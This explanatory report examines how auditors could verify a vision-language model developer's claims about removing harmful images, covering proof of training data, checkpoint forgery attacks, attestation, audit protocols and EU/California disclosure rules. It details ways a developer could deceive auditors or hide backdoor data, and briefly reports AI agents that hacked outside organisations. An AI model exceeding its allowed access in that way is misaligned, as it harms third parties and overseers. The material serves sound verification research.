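With open weights, a checker can sometimes narrow down where a skill came from. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2, which Google has released. A checker could train one small classifier to recognize the symbols using features from the original encoder, and another using features from Qwen3-VL's version. If both do equally well, Qwen3-VL probably inherited this part of the skill from SigLIP 2. If the classifier using Qwen3-VL's features does much better, the improvement came from Alibaba's training, but the cause could still be news photographs or safety examples.

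A failed probe is also weak evidence that the data was clean. The model may be able to recognize what a picture shows but refuse to describe it. A checker can remove many refusals by retraining the model, but the model may still do badly on the category. This can happen even when the training data included the category: hate classifiers do badly at detecting hate, though their developers trained them on hateful images.

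### Why presence is easier to show than absence

If a marker test shows that a developer used pages from an adult website, it disproves any claim that the developer excluded the site. A well-matched dataset test can support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker.

Even then, the result may not show when the images entered training or who added them. Lantern-VL's developer deleted images from the pretraining data and then used 20,000 of them for refusal training, so a positive test on those wouldn't show that the filter had failed. If Lantern-VL inherited its encoder, the encoder's maker may also have trained on the images. Running the same test on the original encoder could help show whether it did.

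No test of this kind can show that a model's training data contained no harmful images. The checker can test only the images they have, and the developer may have used millions of others. Most checkers can't test for CSAM at all, because they aren't allowed to possess the test images.

A negative result is weak evidence even for the images that the checker has. Suppose a developer used 20 of a website's 10,000 pictures, and the test again flags 10 percent of used images and 1 percent of others. It would flag about 102 pictures on average, compared with 100 if the developer had used none. Chance alone could easily move the total by 10 in either direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem.

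These tests also can't confirm a developer's counts for each category. Suppose the test flags 1.45 percent of the website's pictures. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the correction used for image classifiers gives (1.45 − 1) / (10 − 1), an estimate that the developer used about 5 percent of them. If the false-positive rate is 1.45 percent instead, the estimate falls to zero, and if it is 0.5 percent, the estimate rises to 10 percent. A sample of 300 comparison images is too small to distinguish between these rates.

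The result would also not show whether a content claim is true, because it estimates how many of the checker's images the developer used, not how many of the developer's images are harmful. A developer could have used every picture on that website and still have a dataset in which sexual images are extremely rare, or have used none of them and have a dataset full of sexual images from elsewhere.

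## Checking the claim with the developer's cooperation

If a developer gives an auditor access to its private training data, the auditor can sample the images and count the harmful ones, as with a public dataset. But the developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train the model on a different one. The auditor's report would then accurately describe the clean dataset but not the one used for training.

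A complete check has to confirm that the dataset matches the claimed count for each harm category and that the released weights were trained on that dataset. Counting takes labour and a good classifier. Confirming what the weights were trained on is much harder, and most of the research is about that.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, which links a model's weights to the data used to train them. A developer should nearly always pass the check if it is honest about its data and fail if it lies. The work builds on a wider plan for enforcing rules on large training runs from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

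The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues reject this because a government that did it routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The weights wouldn't match exactly anyway, because of small random differences in how hardware does arithmetic. Instead, the developer gives the auditor a training record with three parts:

- the training data, in the order the model saw it;
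- the code, the settings (such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights) and the random seeds;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

A record like this is easy to fake. For example, a developer could claim that training started from finished weights and that the listed data hardly changed them. The auditor has several ways to catch fakes.

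The most reliable is to retrain a segment, meaning the stretch between two checkpoints. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the listed data and measures how far the result is from the developer's next checkpoint:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W is the developer's next one and Ŵ is the auditor's. If both moved 10 units from the start and ended up 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is within the range that hardware differences would cause.

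Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor does it for only a few segments. Choi and colleagues check the rest by measuring memorization, because a model is unusually good at predicting data it has just seen. They define the memorization of an item as the model's average loss on held-out data minus its loss on that item, where loss measures how badly the model predicts something. If the developer's record is accurate, memorization of a segment's items jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fades. If the jump is missing, the developer probably didn't train on that segment to produce that checkpoint.

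The auditor can use the same jumps to put an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The auditor first finds the jump size that 10 percent of held-out items fall below. If the developer had trained on none of the listed items, about 10 percent of those would fall below it too. If only 2 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 20 percent of the segment.

Finally, the developer has to let the data determine the order of training. It computes a hash of every item, combines the hashes into a single random seed, and uses the seed to set both the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing one pixel of one image changes the seed and reshuffles the items. If a developer trained on pornography and later deleted it from the record, the remaining images would produce a different order, which wouldn't match the pattern of memorization in the checkpoints.

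#### The attacks they tried

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small text model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then simulated four kinds of fraud.

| Attack | What the developer does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the checkpoints of two training runs to hide the early data of one | A huge change in the weights at the join, and no memory of the segments before it |
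| Interpolation | Fills the gap with averages of two checkpoints | The averages show no memorization of the data listed for them |
| Data subtraction | Skips some of the listed data | Too many listed items with a small jump |
| Data addition | Trains on extra data that it doesn't list | A larger change in the weights, then retraining |

A developer hiding harmful images would use data addition. The memorization test can't detect this because the auditor doesn't have the hidden items to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent of computer code, the weights changed noticeably more than in neighbouring segments, and retraining confirmed the fraud. A developer could keep the change in the weights normal by skipping an equal amount of listed data, but the test for skipped data could then expose it. A modest amount of extra data in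 a few segments would still go undetected.

The memorization and ordering tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as training. The auditor computes losses for four samples, each about 1 percent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the item. Retraining segments takes additional compute. The memorization pattern also appeared in all three Pythia text models tested, which had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

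#### What remained open

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a first proposal with no mathematical guarantee. They say the tests can't yet detect a few copyrighted items in the training data, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) or small direct edits to the weights. A developer might also disguise extra data by secretly lowering the learning rate. All the experiments used text models.

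VLMs add two difficulties. The rule about order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which the Qwen team used for Qwen3-VL, because the model produces much of the data as it trains. The rule also assumes random starting weights, while most VLMs start from an existing encoder and language model. Starting weights that were already public could probably be used instead, since the developer couldn't have chosen them to fit a false record. The proof would then cover only the later training, not the data used to train the encoder. Google trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from scratch without an encoder, so a proof for such a model could start from random weights.

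### Forged records and exact replay

Proof of training data grew out of proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle who had trained a model. A thief who has copied the weights can't easily produce the training checkpoints that led to them. The method only has to stop forgeries that take less computing than honest training, since a thief gains nothing from one that takes more. A developer with illegal images to hide might accept the extra computing, so a proof of training data has to resist those forgeries too.

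Proof of learning is weak even against forgeries that take little compute. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a forger who makes up checkpoints that are very close together, then alters training examples slightly so that training on them barely changes the model. When the auditor retrains from one of these checkpoints, the result is close to the next made-up one, so the forgery passes.

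This forgery works if the auditor allows a fixed distance between the forger's checkpoint and the auditor's own. The error formula above, which Choi and colleagues took from Fang and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness. If the forger's checkpoint moves by 0.001 and the auditor's doesn't move, the error is 0.001 divided by half of 0.001, which is 2, far too high to pass. Deriving the order from the data also makes it much harder to tailor examples to a particular checkpoint.

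A successful forgery would seriously weaken claims about harmful content in the training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if the same weights have two valid training records, the model can appear to have been both trained and not trained on an item. The developer could then show the auditor the record without the item. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some forgers invent data or training methods and then train with them, while others invent the checkpoints first and then look for data and methods to match. Choi and colleagues' rule about order mainly defends against the second kind.

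A developer could still hide small additions to the training data within the hardware differences that the auditor tolerates. These differences arise because computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences by forcing every chip to add in the same order. They trained a text model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same result, unless the original step included an unlisted document, which would almost certainly change the result.

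Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, replaying one typical step would take about 15 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years. They suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps. Until the volunteers have covered every step, an unchecked step could contain a backdoor.

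### Proofs without showing the data

In all of these methods, someone outside the company sees the training data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, and it can keep the inputs secret.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. The commitments are short codes that fix the dataset and weights without revealing them. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the data or weights, and the developer supplies the answer with a proof. For a VLM, the function could run a harm classifier on the training images and count the images it flags in each category.

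This would connect the dataset to both the counts and the weights, and the public would have to trust only the cryptography and the published code. However, people can't measure how many images the classifier got wrong without looking at some of them, so the developer would have to reveal at least a random sample for people to label.

Computation is the bigger obstacle. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each proof shows that a model came from a public starting point, by a declared method, using data the developer had committed to. It can also enforce limits on how much data comes from each source. The proof takes up 4 to 6 megabytes and anyone can check it in less than 0.2 seconds, but producing it takes 16.8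 to 31.2 seconds for every training step.

If each step covers one sequence of 2,048 tokens, proving 1.2 million fine-tuning samples of that length would take a single prover at least 230 days. Proving Qwen3-VL's multimodal pretraining, with 2.2 trillion tokens, would take more than 570 years. Many machines could share the work, but the pretraining figure is too low because full pretraining updates far more weights than LoRA does. Such proofs are realistic for fine-tuning but not yet for pretraining.

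### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation takes far fewer resources, but it requires trusting a chip maker. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for training. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The developer can't change the code or the data afterwards without invalidating the signed report.

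Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL* that an ordinary attestation describes the protected memory as it was when the program started. It shows that the developer loaded the right program, but usually not which data the program then read. Attackers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory, for example by measuring how long operations take. Anyone who steals a signing key this way can sign false attestations.

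Guo and colleagues designed a system that depends less on secrecy. For each processing step, it signs a record containing hashes of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor can follow these records from the raw data through filtering to the finished model. The signing keys stay in hardware that software can't read, so the records should remain sound even if someone sees all the data. The design needs changes to the chips' built-in software, so the researchers tested a slightly less secure version on existing AMD processors. This version slowed training by less than 12 percent in tests of federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data.

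Zingg and colleagues write that, as of October 2026, researchers had shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Those limits may not last, because Nvidia's H100 can extend the protected area to the graphics chip. Zingg and colleagues consider proof of learning too fragile and think zero-knowledge proofs of training require too much computation. They conclude that users of the largest models still have to trust someone about where the weights came from.

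They also argue that attested training gives the public full guarantees only if the data, code and weights are all open. That is true for someone who wants to inspect the data, but checking a claim about harm categories requires less openness. If one signed report gives the counts for a dataset with a certain hash, and another records that training on a dataset with the same hash produced the released weights, a reader can compare the hashes to check that the counts describe the training data, without seeing any images. The classifier and training code must still be public, or an auditor must read them, because otherwise the signature proves only that an unknown program ran.

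### A protocol for a vision-language model

These methods can be combined, with attestation used to check the counts and random retraining to check the weights. Running a classifier takes far less computing than training a model, so current hardware can probably handle the attested part. Nobody seems to have tried the combination on a VLM.

Lantern-VL, the invented model, has 8 billion parameters. Its developer crawled 400 million images and deleted 5.2 million of them, leaving 394.8 million.

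1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the remaining data. It hashes every image with its caption, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. Any change to any item would change this final hash. The developer can later prove that an item belongs to the dataset by revealing about 29 other hashes.

2. The developer and the auditor agree on a harm classifier, including its exact version, written policy and threshold. The developer runs it on every image inside secure hardware. The program computes the fingerprint from the same files it classifies, because otherwise the developer could feed it clean images and attach the fingerprint of another dataset. The hardware signs the fingerprint, the hash of the program and the count for each category. If the developer's earlier statement is true, the report will show about 0.9 million flagged images, all for weapons or drugs.

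3. The auditor draws a random sample of flagged and passed images, and people label them to measure the classifier's errors.

4. The developer trains the model in an order that the fingerprint determines, and saves a checkpoint after each of 10,000 segments. When training ends, it publishes a fingerprint of all the checkpoints, including the released weights.

5. Only then does a public source of random numbers select 300 segments. The auditor gets the data and starting checkpoint for each, confirms that the items belong to the published dataset, retrains and compares the results.

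The last two steps follow the design of *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking companies that fine-tune models for clients. The order of events matters because a developer that knew the 300 segments in advance could train honestly on those and cheat on the rest. Each checkpoint must also include everything that affects the next step, such as the optimizer's running averages (which it uses to decide how to update each weight) and the position in the data. Xia and colleagues exactly replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

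If the developer altered a share f of the segments, the chance that n random checks include at least one altered segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Altered segments, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 100 (1 percent) | 95% |
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 26% |
| 1 (0.01 percent) | 3% |

These figures assume that retraining always exposes an altered segment. If only one segment was altered, the auditor would have to retrain 9,500 of the run's 10,000 segments to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

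If each image is used once, a segment contains about 39,500 images. Hiding that many extra pornographic images in one segment would raise their share of the training data by 0.01 percentage points, too little to affect most claims about prevalence. But it would make a claim that the data contains none false, and that many images could be more than enough to plant a backdoor.

Retraining 300 segments takes about 3 percent of the compute used for the original training. Shorter segments would reduce the compute needed for each check but require more storage. At 10 bytes per parameter, the precision used for Open-1B, one checkpoint takes up 80 gigabytes and 10,000 take up 800 terabytes.

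An auditor might do better by concentrating on steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the change to the weights. This method caught altered learning rates well and cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests. It was poor at catching skipped updates, where the audit took 38 percent longer than with purely random checks. Some checks should always be random, because the developer reports the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them.

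The protocol covers only the dataset that was fingerprinted. Lantern-VL's refusal training, which used 20,000 of the deleted images, would need its own fingerprint and counts. If the developer left that stage out, every signature would still be valid, so checking the signatures would not reveal the omission.

### An auditor with confidential access

A much simpler option is for the developer to let an auditor examine its data, code and records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor draws the random samples, has people label the images, reads the filtering code and reruns it on part of the original crawl. This needs no special hardware or changes to training. People can also notice problems that a fixed classifier would miss, such as a category the developer defined too narrowly.

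The public then has to trust the auditor, and the auditor still has to trust the developer about which data the developer used. Zingg and colleagues warn that if auditors can't connect the weights to the data, they may be examining data that wasn't used in training. They add that a government's approval usually inspires trust, which is a problem if the government couldn't verify what it approved.

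The table compares what each option can settle for Lantern-VL.

| Claim | Confidential access | Worked protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the filter it describes | Largely, by reading the code and rerunning it | Only if the developer also fingerprints the original crawl and attests the filtering |
| A harm category makes up a certain share of the dataset | Yes, within sampling error | Yes, if people measure the classifier's errors |
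| The developer's own labels are accurate | Yes, by relabelling a sample | No, unless the auditor adds a check of those labels |
| The released weights came from this dataset | No, unless the auditor can test training records | Yes, except for small or rare additions |
| The training data contains no harmful images at all | No | No |

Of the two, only confidential access is still possible for models that are already public, because the protocol requires a fingerprint from before training. Alibaba could show an auditor the multimodal data for Qwen3-VL, the data order, and any checkpoints it kept. The auditor could then look for the jumps in memorization, as Choi and colleagues did with Pythia, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. If the jumps appeared where they should, that would be good evidence that Alibaba had trained on the data it showed, but not that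 it had shown everything.

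## Disclosure rules and audit practices that could close the gap

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but neither requires them to publish how many harmful images they found in it or how many their filters missed. The EU's rules for this description are detailed enough that researchers in Dublin have graded how well developers follow them.

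### The EU's public training summary

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a training summary by the day of release. The deadline for older models is 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. VLMs can generate language, but training a small one may not take that many operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would have to train on more than about 2 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

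The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which has three sections:

- General information covers the provider, the model, any general-purpose model it was built from, the languages in the data and a rough size for each type of data. For images there are only three sizes: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion.
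- The list of data sources covers public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Companies must name each large public dataset and link to it. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most content, which means the top 10 percent of domains. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- Data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

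In the field on illegal content, companies describe in general terms how they kept out material that is illegal in the EU, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" when the data is likely to contain illegal material, particularly CSAM and terrorist content. Companies don't have to reveal details of their internal practices, so they can leave out counts and error rates. The field doesn't cover legal pornography or photographs of gore, so a company could complete it properly without mentioning either.

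Some of the rules suit language models better than VLMs. Companies don't have to report AI-written descriptions of images as synthetic data, so the Qwen team could leave out the captions that Qwen2.5-VL rewrote. Companies must name any general-purpose model they built on, but a vision encoder such as SigLIP 2 probably isn't one, because it doesn't generate language. The summary is supposed to cover every stage of training, but it is unclear whether that includes an encoder's earlier training at another company. Companies report the size of the data after filtering, so a reader can't work out how much they removed.

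The list of web domains would be the most useful disclosure for checking a claim about harmful images. The auditors of CommonPool used the categories of the source websites to estimate how much adult material the dataset contained. Anyone could do the same with a published list, without looking at any images, although the list would leave out most small sites.

#### What open-source models are exempt from

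EU law normally requires companies to give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models. As Chae and colleagues explain, this duty doesn't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it are public. Models that pose a systemic risk, which is presumed when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, don't get the exemption. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training data. For most VLMs released under Apache 2.0, this summary is therefore the only detailed description of training data that EU law requires the developer to give anyone outside the authorities.

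Companies that aren't exempt can meet the documentation duty by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission and the member states have accepted as adequate. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the origin of the training data, copyright, and the model's capabilities, limits and intended uses. The form resembles a model card, but the law requires companies to share its contents with the businesses that build on their models, not with the public. A business that builds on a closed VLM may therefore have a right to more documentation than one that builds on an open-weight VLM.

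#### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU couldn't penalize anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

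The approach of enforcement seems to have prompted developers to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026), and one of those was a Microsoft document that may not have been meant as a summary. By the beginning of December, the same project had found 80. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but the first version of its summary is dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began.

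Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which adds that the EU's technology commissioner did not name the recipients. The AI Office is also investigating the training summaries. But the first big test of the rules concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No company seems to have been fined over a training summary by early December 2026.

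Enforcement wouldn't settle whether a filtering claim is true. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but won't check whether the company used specific content in training. The office would also struggle to staff such checks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

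### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. xAI sued to block the law in the last days of 2025, so anyone who plans to rely on it should check the status of that case.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws like California's and the EU's won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. This criticism applies well to harmful content, since a developer can comply with these laws without defining "unsafe".

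Another California law, which addresses severe risks from frontier models, covers even less of this subject. Chae and colleagues point out that its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most open-weight models.

### The Dublin grades

The grading project belongs to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, broke the official form into 242 questions, such as whether a company links to every dataset it names. An evaluator scores each question 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight between 1 and 25. Questions that don't apply to a model don't count. The points add up to two percentages, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find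 and understand it).

One evaluator scored the first five summaries, then reviewed the results with a second evaluator. They recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring independently would have given a better idea of how much the grades depend on the grader.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) lists 80 summaries, and the researchers have graded 64 of them. It also lists 46 models that the researchers think need a summary but for which they couldn't find one.

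| Grade | Minimum score | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 95% | 2 | 7 |
| A | 90% | 4 | 0 |
| B+ | 80% | 7 | 4 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| C+ | 60% | 24 | 9 |
| C | 50% | 22 | 17 |
| D+ | 40% | 1 | 24 |
| D | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of the summaries got a C+ or C for transparency, and the most common grade for usefulness was D+. All seven A+ grades for usefulness went to four small or publicly supported developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. Every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+.

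A good grade doesn't always mean that the company disclosed a lot. Bria got a B+ and an A+, but it trained its 3.2 model only on licensed data, for which the form requires little more than ticking a box for the type of data. Conversely, IBM had the highest score ever on the Stanford transparency index, yet four of its models, including Granite 4.1 Vision, are on the list of missing summaries. IBM may have published much of the same information elsewhere, or the researchers may have overlooked a summary.

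Of the four VLMs compared earlier, Apertus 1.5 got a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Muse Glimmer got a C and a D+. No Qwen model appears on any of the lab's lists, including the list of missing summaries, so the grades give no information about Alibaba.

#### How Gemma 4 got its score

The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's summary 59.5 percent for transparency and 53.6 percent for usefulness, a C for both. (The lab's overview gives it a C+ for transparency, perhaps because someone rounded the score up to 60.) For transparency, the section on public data sources scored 6.9 percent and the section on data processing scored 90 percent.

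Companies should name and link their large public datasets, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) instead has only a sentence about data from education, government, law and research. It gives almost the same description in place of the list of web domains.

The 90 percent is more surprising, because data processing includes the field on illegal content. Google writes there that its process "may involve filtering" harmful content, including content that is pornographic, violent or illegal under CSAM laws. This statement is nearly impossible to disprove, since it would be true even if Google had filtered nothing. It is also weaker than the claim in the model card, where Google says it applied rigorous CSAM filtering at multiple stages.

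Based on the lab's published scoring weights and the partial scores, Google seems to have got 67.5 of the 75 points that applied to this section. It lost 7.5 points because its description of measures against illegal content earned only half credit. The section still scored well partly because 36 of the 75 points were for accuracy, and Google got all of them. Blankvoort and colleagues say they assume a statement is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Without the accuracy points, the section would have scored about 81 percent.

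None of the scores therefore shows whether a company did what it says it did. The researchers acknowledge this, and they keep the accuracy questions partly so they can record a false statement if someone later exposes one. The grades are good evidence of how well companies complete the form, and the AI Office could start with the list of missing summaries. But even if a company got a perfect score, a reader still couldn't judge how many harmful images its model was trained on.

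### A minimum package for a release

The developer of an open-weight VLM could make its claims checkable by publishing a safety card, counts for each harm category with error rates, safety results with images, a fingerprint of the dataset, a use policy tied to the licence, and a named auditor's report.

Chae and colleagues have written a template for the safety card. In its most valuable part, on the model's ancestry, developers list the models they started from and any that wrote training data, judged answers during training or served as examples to imitate. Other parts cover safety training, refusals in different situations, known failures and gaps in testing. It also includes a warning that the results apply only to the released version.

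The template needs additions before it can support a claim about a VLM's data. It records content filtering only as yes, no or partial. Safety test scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. Safety with images appears only in a list of possible gaps, where developers can tick a box to say they haven't tested it thoroughly. The other items in the package supply the missing information.

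The table shows the package for Lantern-VL, the invented model, whose developer kept 394.8 million images after filtering.

| Item | What the developer publishes | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety card | Encoder from SigLIP 2, language model from Qwen3, some captions written by another model | Which inherited training data the developer's own claims leave out |
| Counts and error rates | Figures for each category, as in the next table | Whether the filter worked, if they can relabel a sample of the data |
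| Safety results with images | Harmful answers to 6.0% of 1,000 harmful requests, or 1.2% with a named filter; refusals of 9% of 1,000 similar harmless requests | The same figures, by rerunning the tests on the public weights |
| Dataset fingerprint | One hash for the 394.8 million images and captions, another for the refusal training data | Whether data shown to an auditor later is the data described at release |
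| Use policy | Part of the licence; users accept it before downloading | Whether the developer forbids a use, and whether the user agreed |
| Named auditor | The firm, who paid it, what it had access to, and its full report | How much checking took place, and who might have influenced it |

The safety results are the easiest item to test, because anyone can download the weights. Developers should also report confidence intervals for them, which here are 4.7 to 7.6 percent for the weights alone and 0.7 to 2.1 percent with the filter.

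Only someone with access to the data can confirm the counts. For these counts, two people independently labelled 500 deleted images in each category and 20,000 random images from the data the developer kept. They began only after the developer had compared the images with lists of known CSAM. The table shows three of the categories and assumes that the two people's final labels are correct.

| Category | Images deleted | Deleted images that were harmful | Harmful images among 20,000 kept | Estimated harmful images left in the data |
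|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content | 4.3 million | 80% | 8 | 158,000 (80,000 to 310,000) |
| Violence | 400,000 | 50% | 14 | 276,000 (165,000 to 464,000) |
| Hate | 100,000 | 60% | 3 | 59,000 (20,000 to 174,000) |

The filter deleted about 3.4 million sexual images and missed about 158,000, so it caught about 96 percent of them. It deleted about 60,000 hateful images and missed nearly as many. The sample contained only three hateful images, so the filter's true detection rate for hate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Readers could not have learned about this difference between the categories from the developer's original claim, "removed unsafe images".

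#### Tying the use policy to the licence

A use policy on a website does little if the licence contradicts it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 often overrides a separate policy, because it grants broad rights and doesn't require users to accept anything. They add that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

One proposal is to revise Apache 2.0 and attach a use policy to it. The Apertus project already takes a simpler step by making users accept its policy before they download the model.

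The revised licence wouldn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on fields of use, and the developer might also lose the EU's exemption for open-source models. Enforcement would remain difficult because a developer can't see what people do with weights on their own computers. But the policy would at least be clear and binding for a company that wants to follow the rules.

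#### Cost, secrecy and legal risk

The Dublin grades suggest that small teams can document data well, although the best of them made this easier by using public or licensed data. Labelling 21,500 images at five seconds each takes about 30 hours per person, and the classifier needs only a few days of computing. An outside auditor would probably cost more than either, and small teams may object to the total cost.

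Chae and colleagues accept that mandatory disclosure can impose needless costs and crowd out more useful information. They reply that readers of safety cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, and recommend not overloading the card with detail. A small team could reasonably publish counts for sexual content, violence and hate, and state that it hasn't measured the other categories.

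Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding data than for withholding counts. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that even complete EU summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the large developers all train on more or less the same public data. This is plausible for web pages but much less so for private collections such as Alibaba's in-house images. This dispute doesn't affect the six items, because none of them reveals the images.

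Legal risk is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding figures on CSAM. Publishing a count means admitting to having downloaded illegal images, so a company has a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by protecting developers that search for such material, report it and delete it promptly.

Making the dataset public would let anyone check the counts, but it could also help people find harmful images. Publishing a list of the images the developer deleted would make that risk greater. The package requires neither, since only the auditor and the people who label the samples need to see any images.

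A developer could publish all six items and still release a dangerous model. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which a company discloses information or satisfies formal measures that do little to improve safety. The six items make this harder because they include figures that can embarrass a developer, such as the count of 59,000 hateful images left in Lantern-VL's data. But they set no limits on those figures, so someone still has to decide that a failure rate is too high and refuse to release, host or buy the model.

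### Who could demand it

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. The Commission can revise the official form, and it could add the number of items checked, the number removed and the filter's error rate to the field on illegal content. However, the law calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, so companies might challenge such a change, and it still wouldn't cover harmful material that is legal. The AI Office can also demand documents from a particular company, but the public may never see them. (China already has companies check samples against a list of harms, without making them publish the results.)

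Hosting platforms could act faster. Companies are already supposed to publish the EU summary wherever they distribute a model, so Hugging Face could ask for a link before it lists a model that needs one. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the lack of summaries they could find as the most prominent difficulty in their work, and requiring a link would help with this. Google keeps Gemma 4's summary on a file server and links to it from a page about transparency. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on a central website.

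Chae and colleagues want platforms to give well-documented models badges and better visibility, and to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A platform can easily check that a developer has filled in a field, but it can't tell whether a count is right without access to the data, so badges for complete cards would reward a false number as much as a true one. A strict platform might also lose models to a competitor with looser rules.

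Buyers know best which harms matter to them. A company that makes software for schools could refuse to buy any VLM unless the developer provides counts for sexual content and results from tests with images. But someone who downloads free weights has little power to negotiate, because they aren't paying the developer. Governments and large companies that pay for hosting or support have much more power, and public bodies could write the six items into their tenders.

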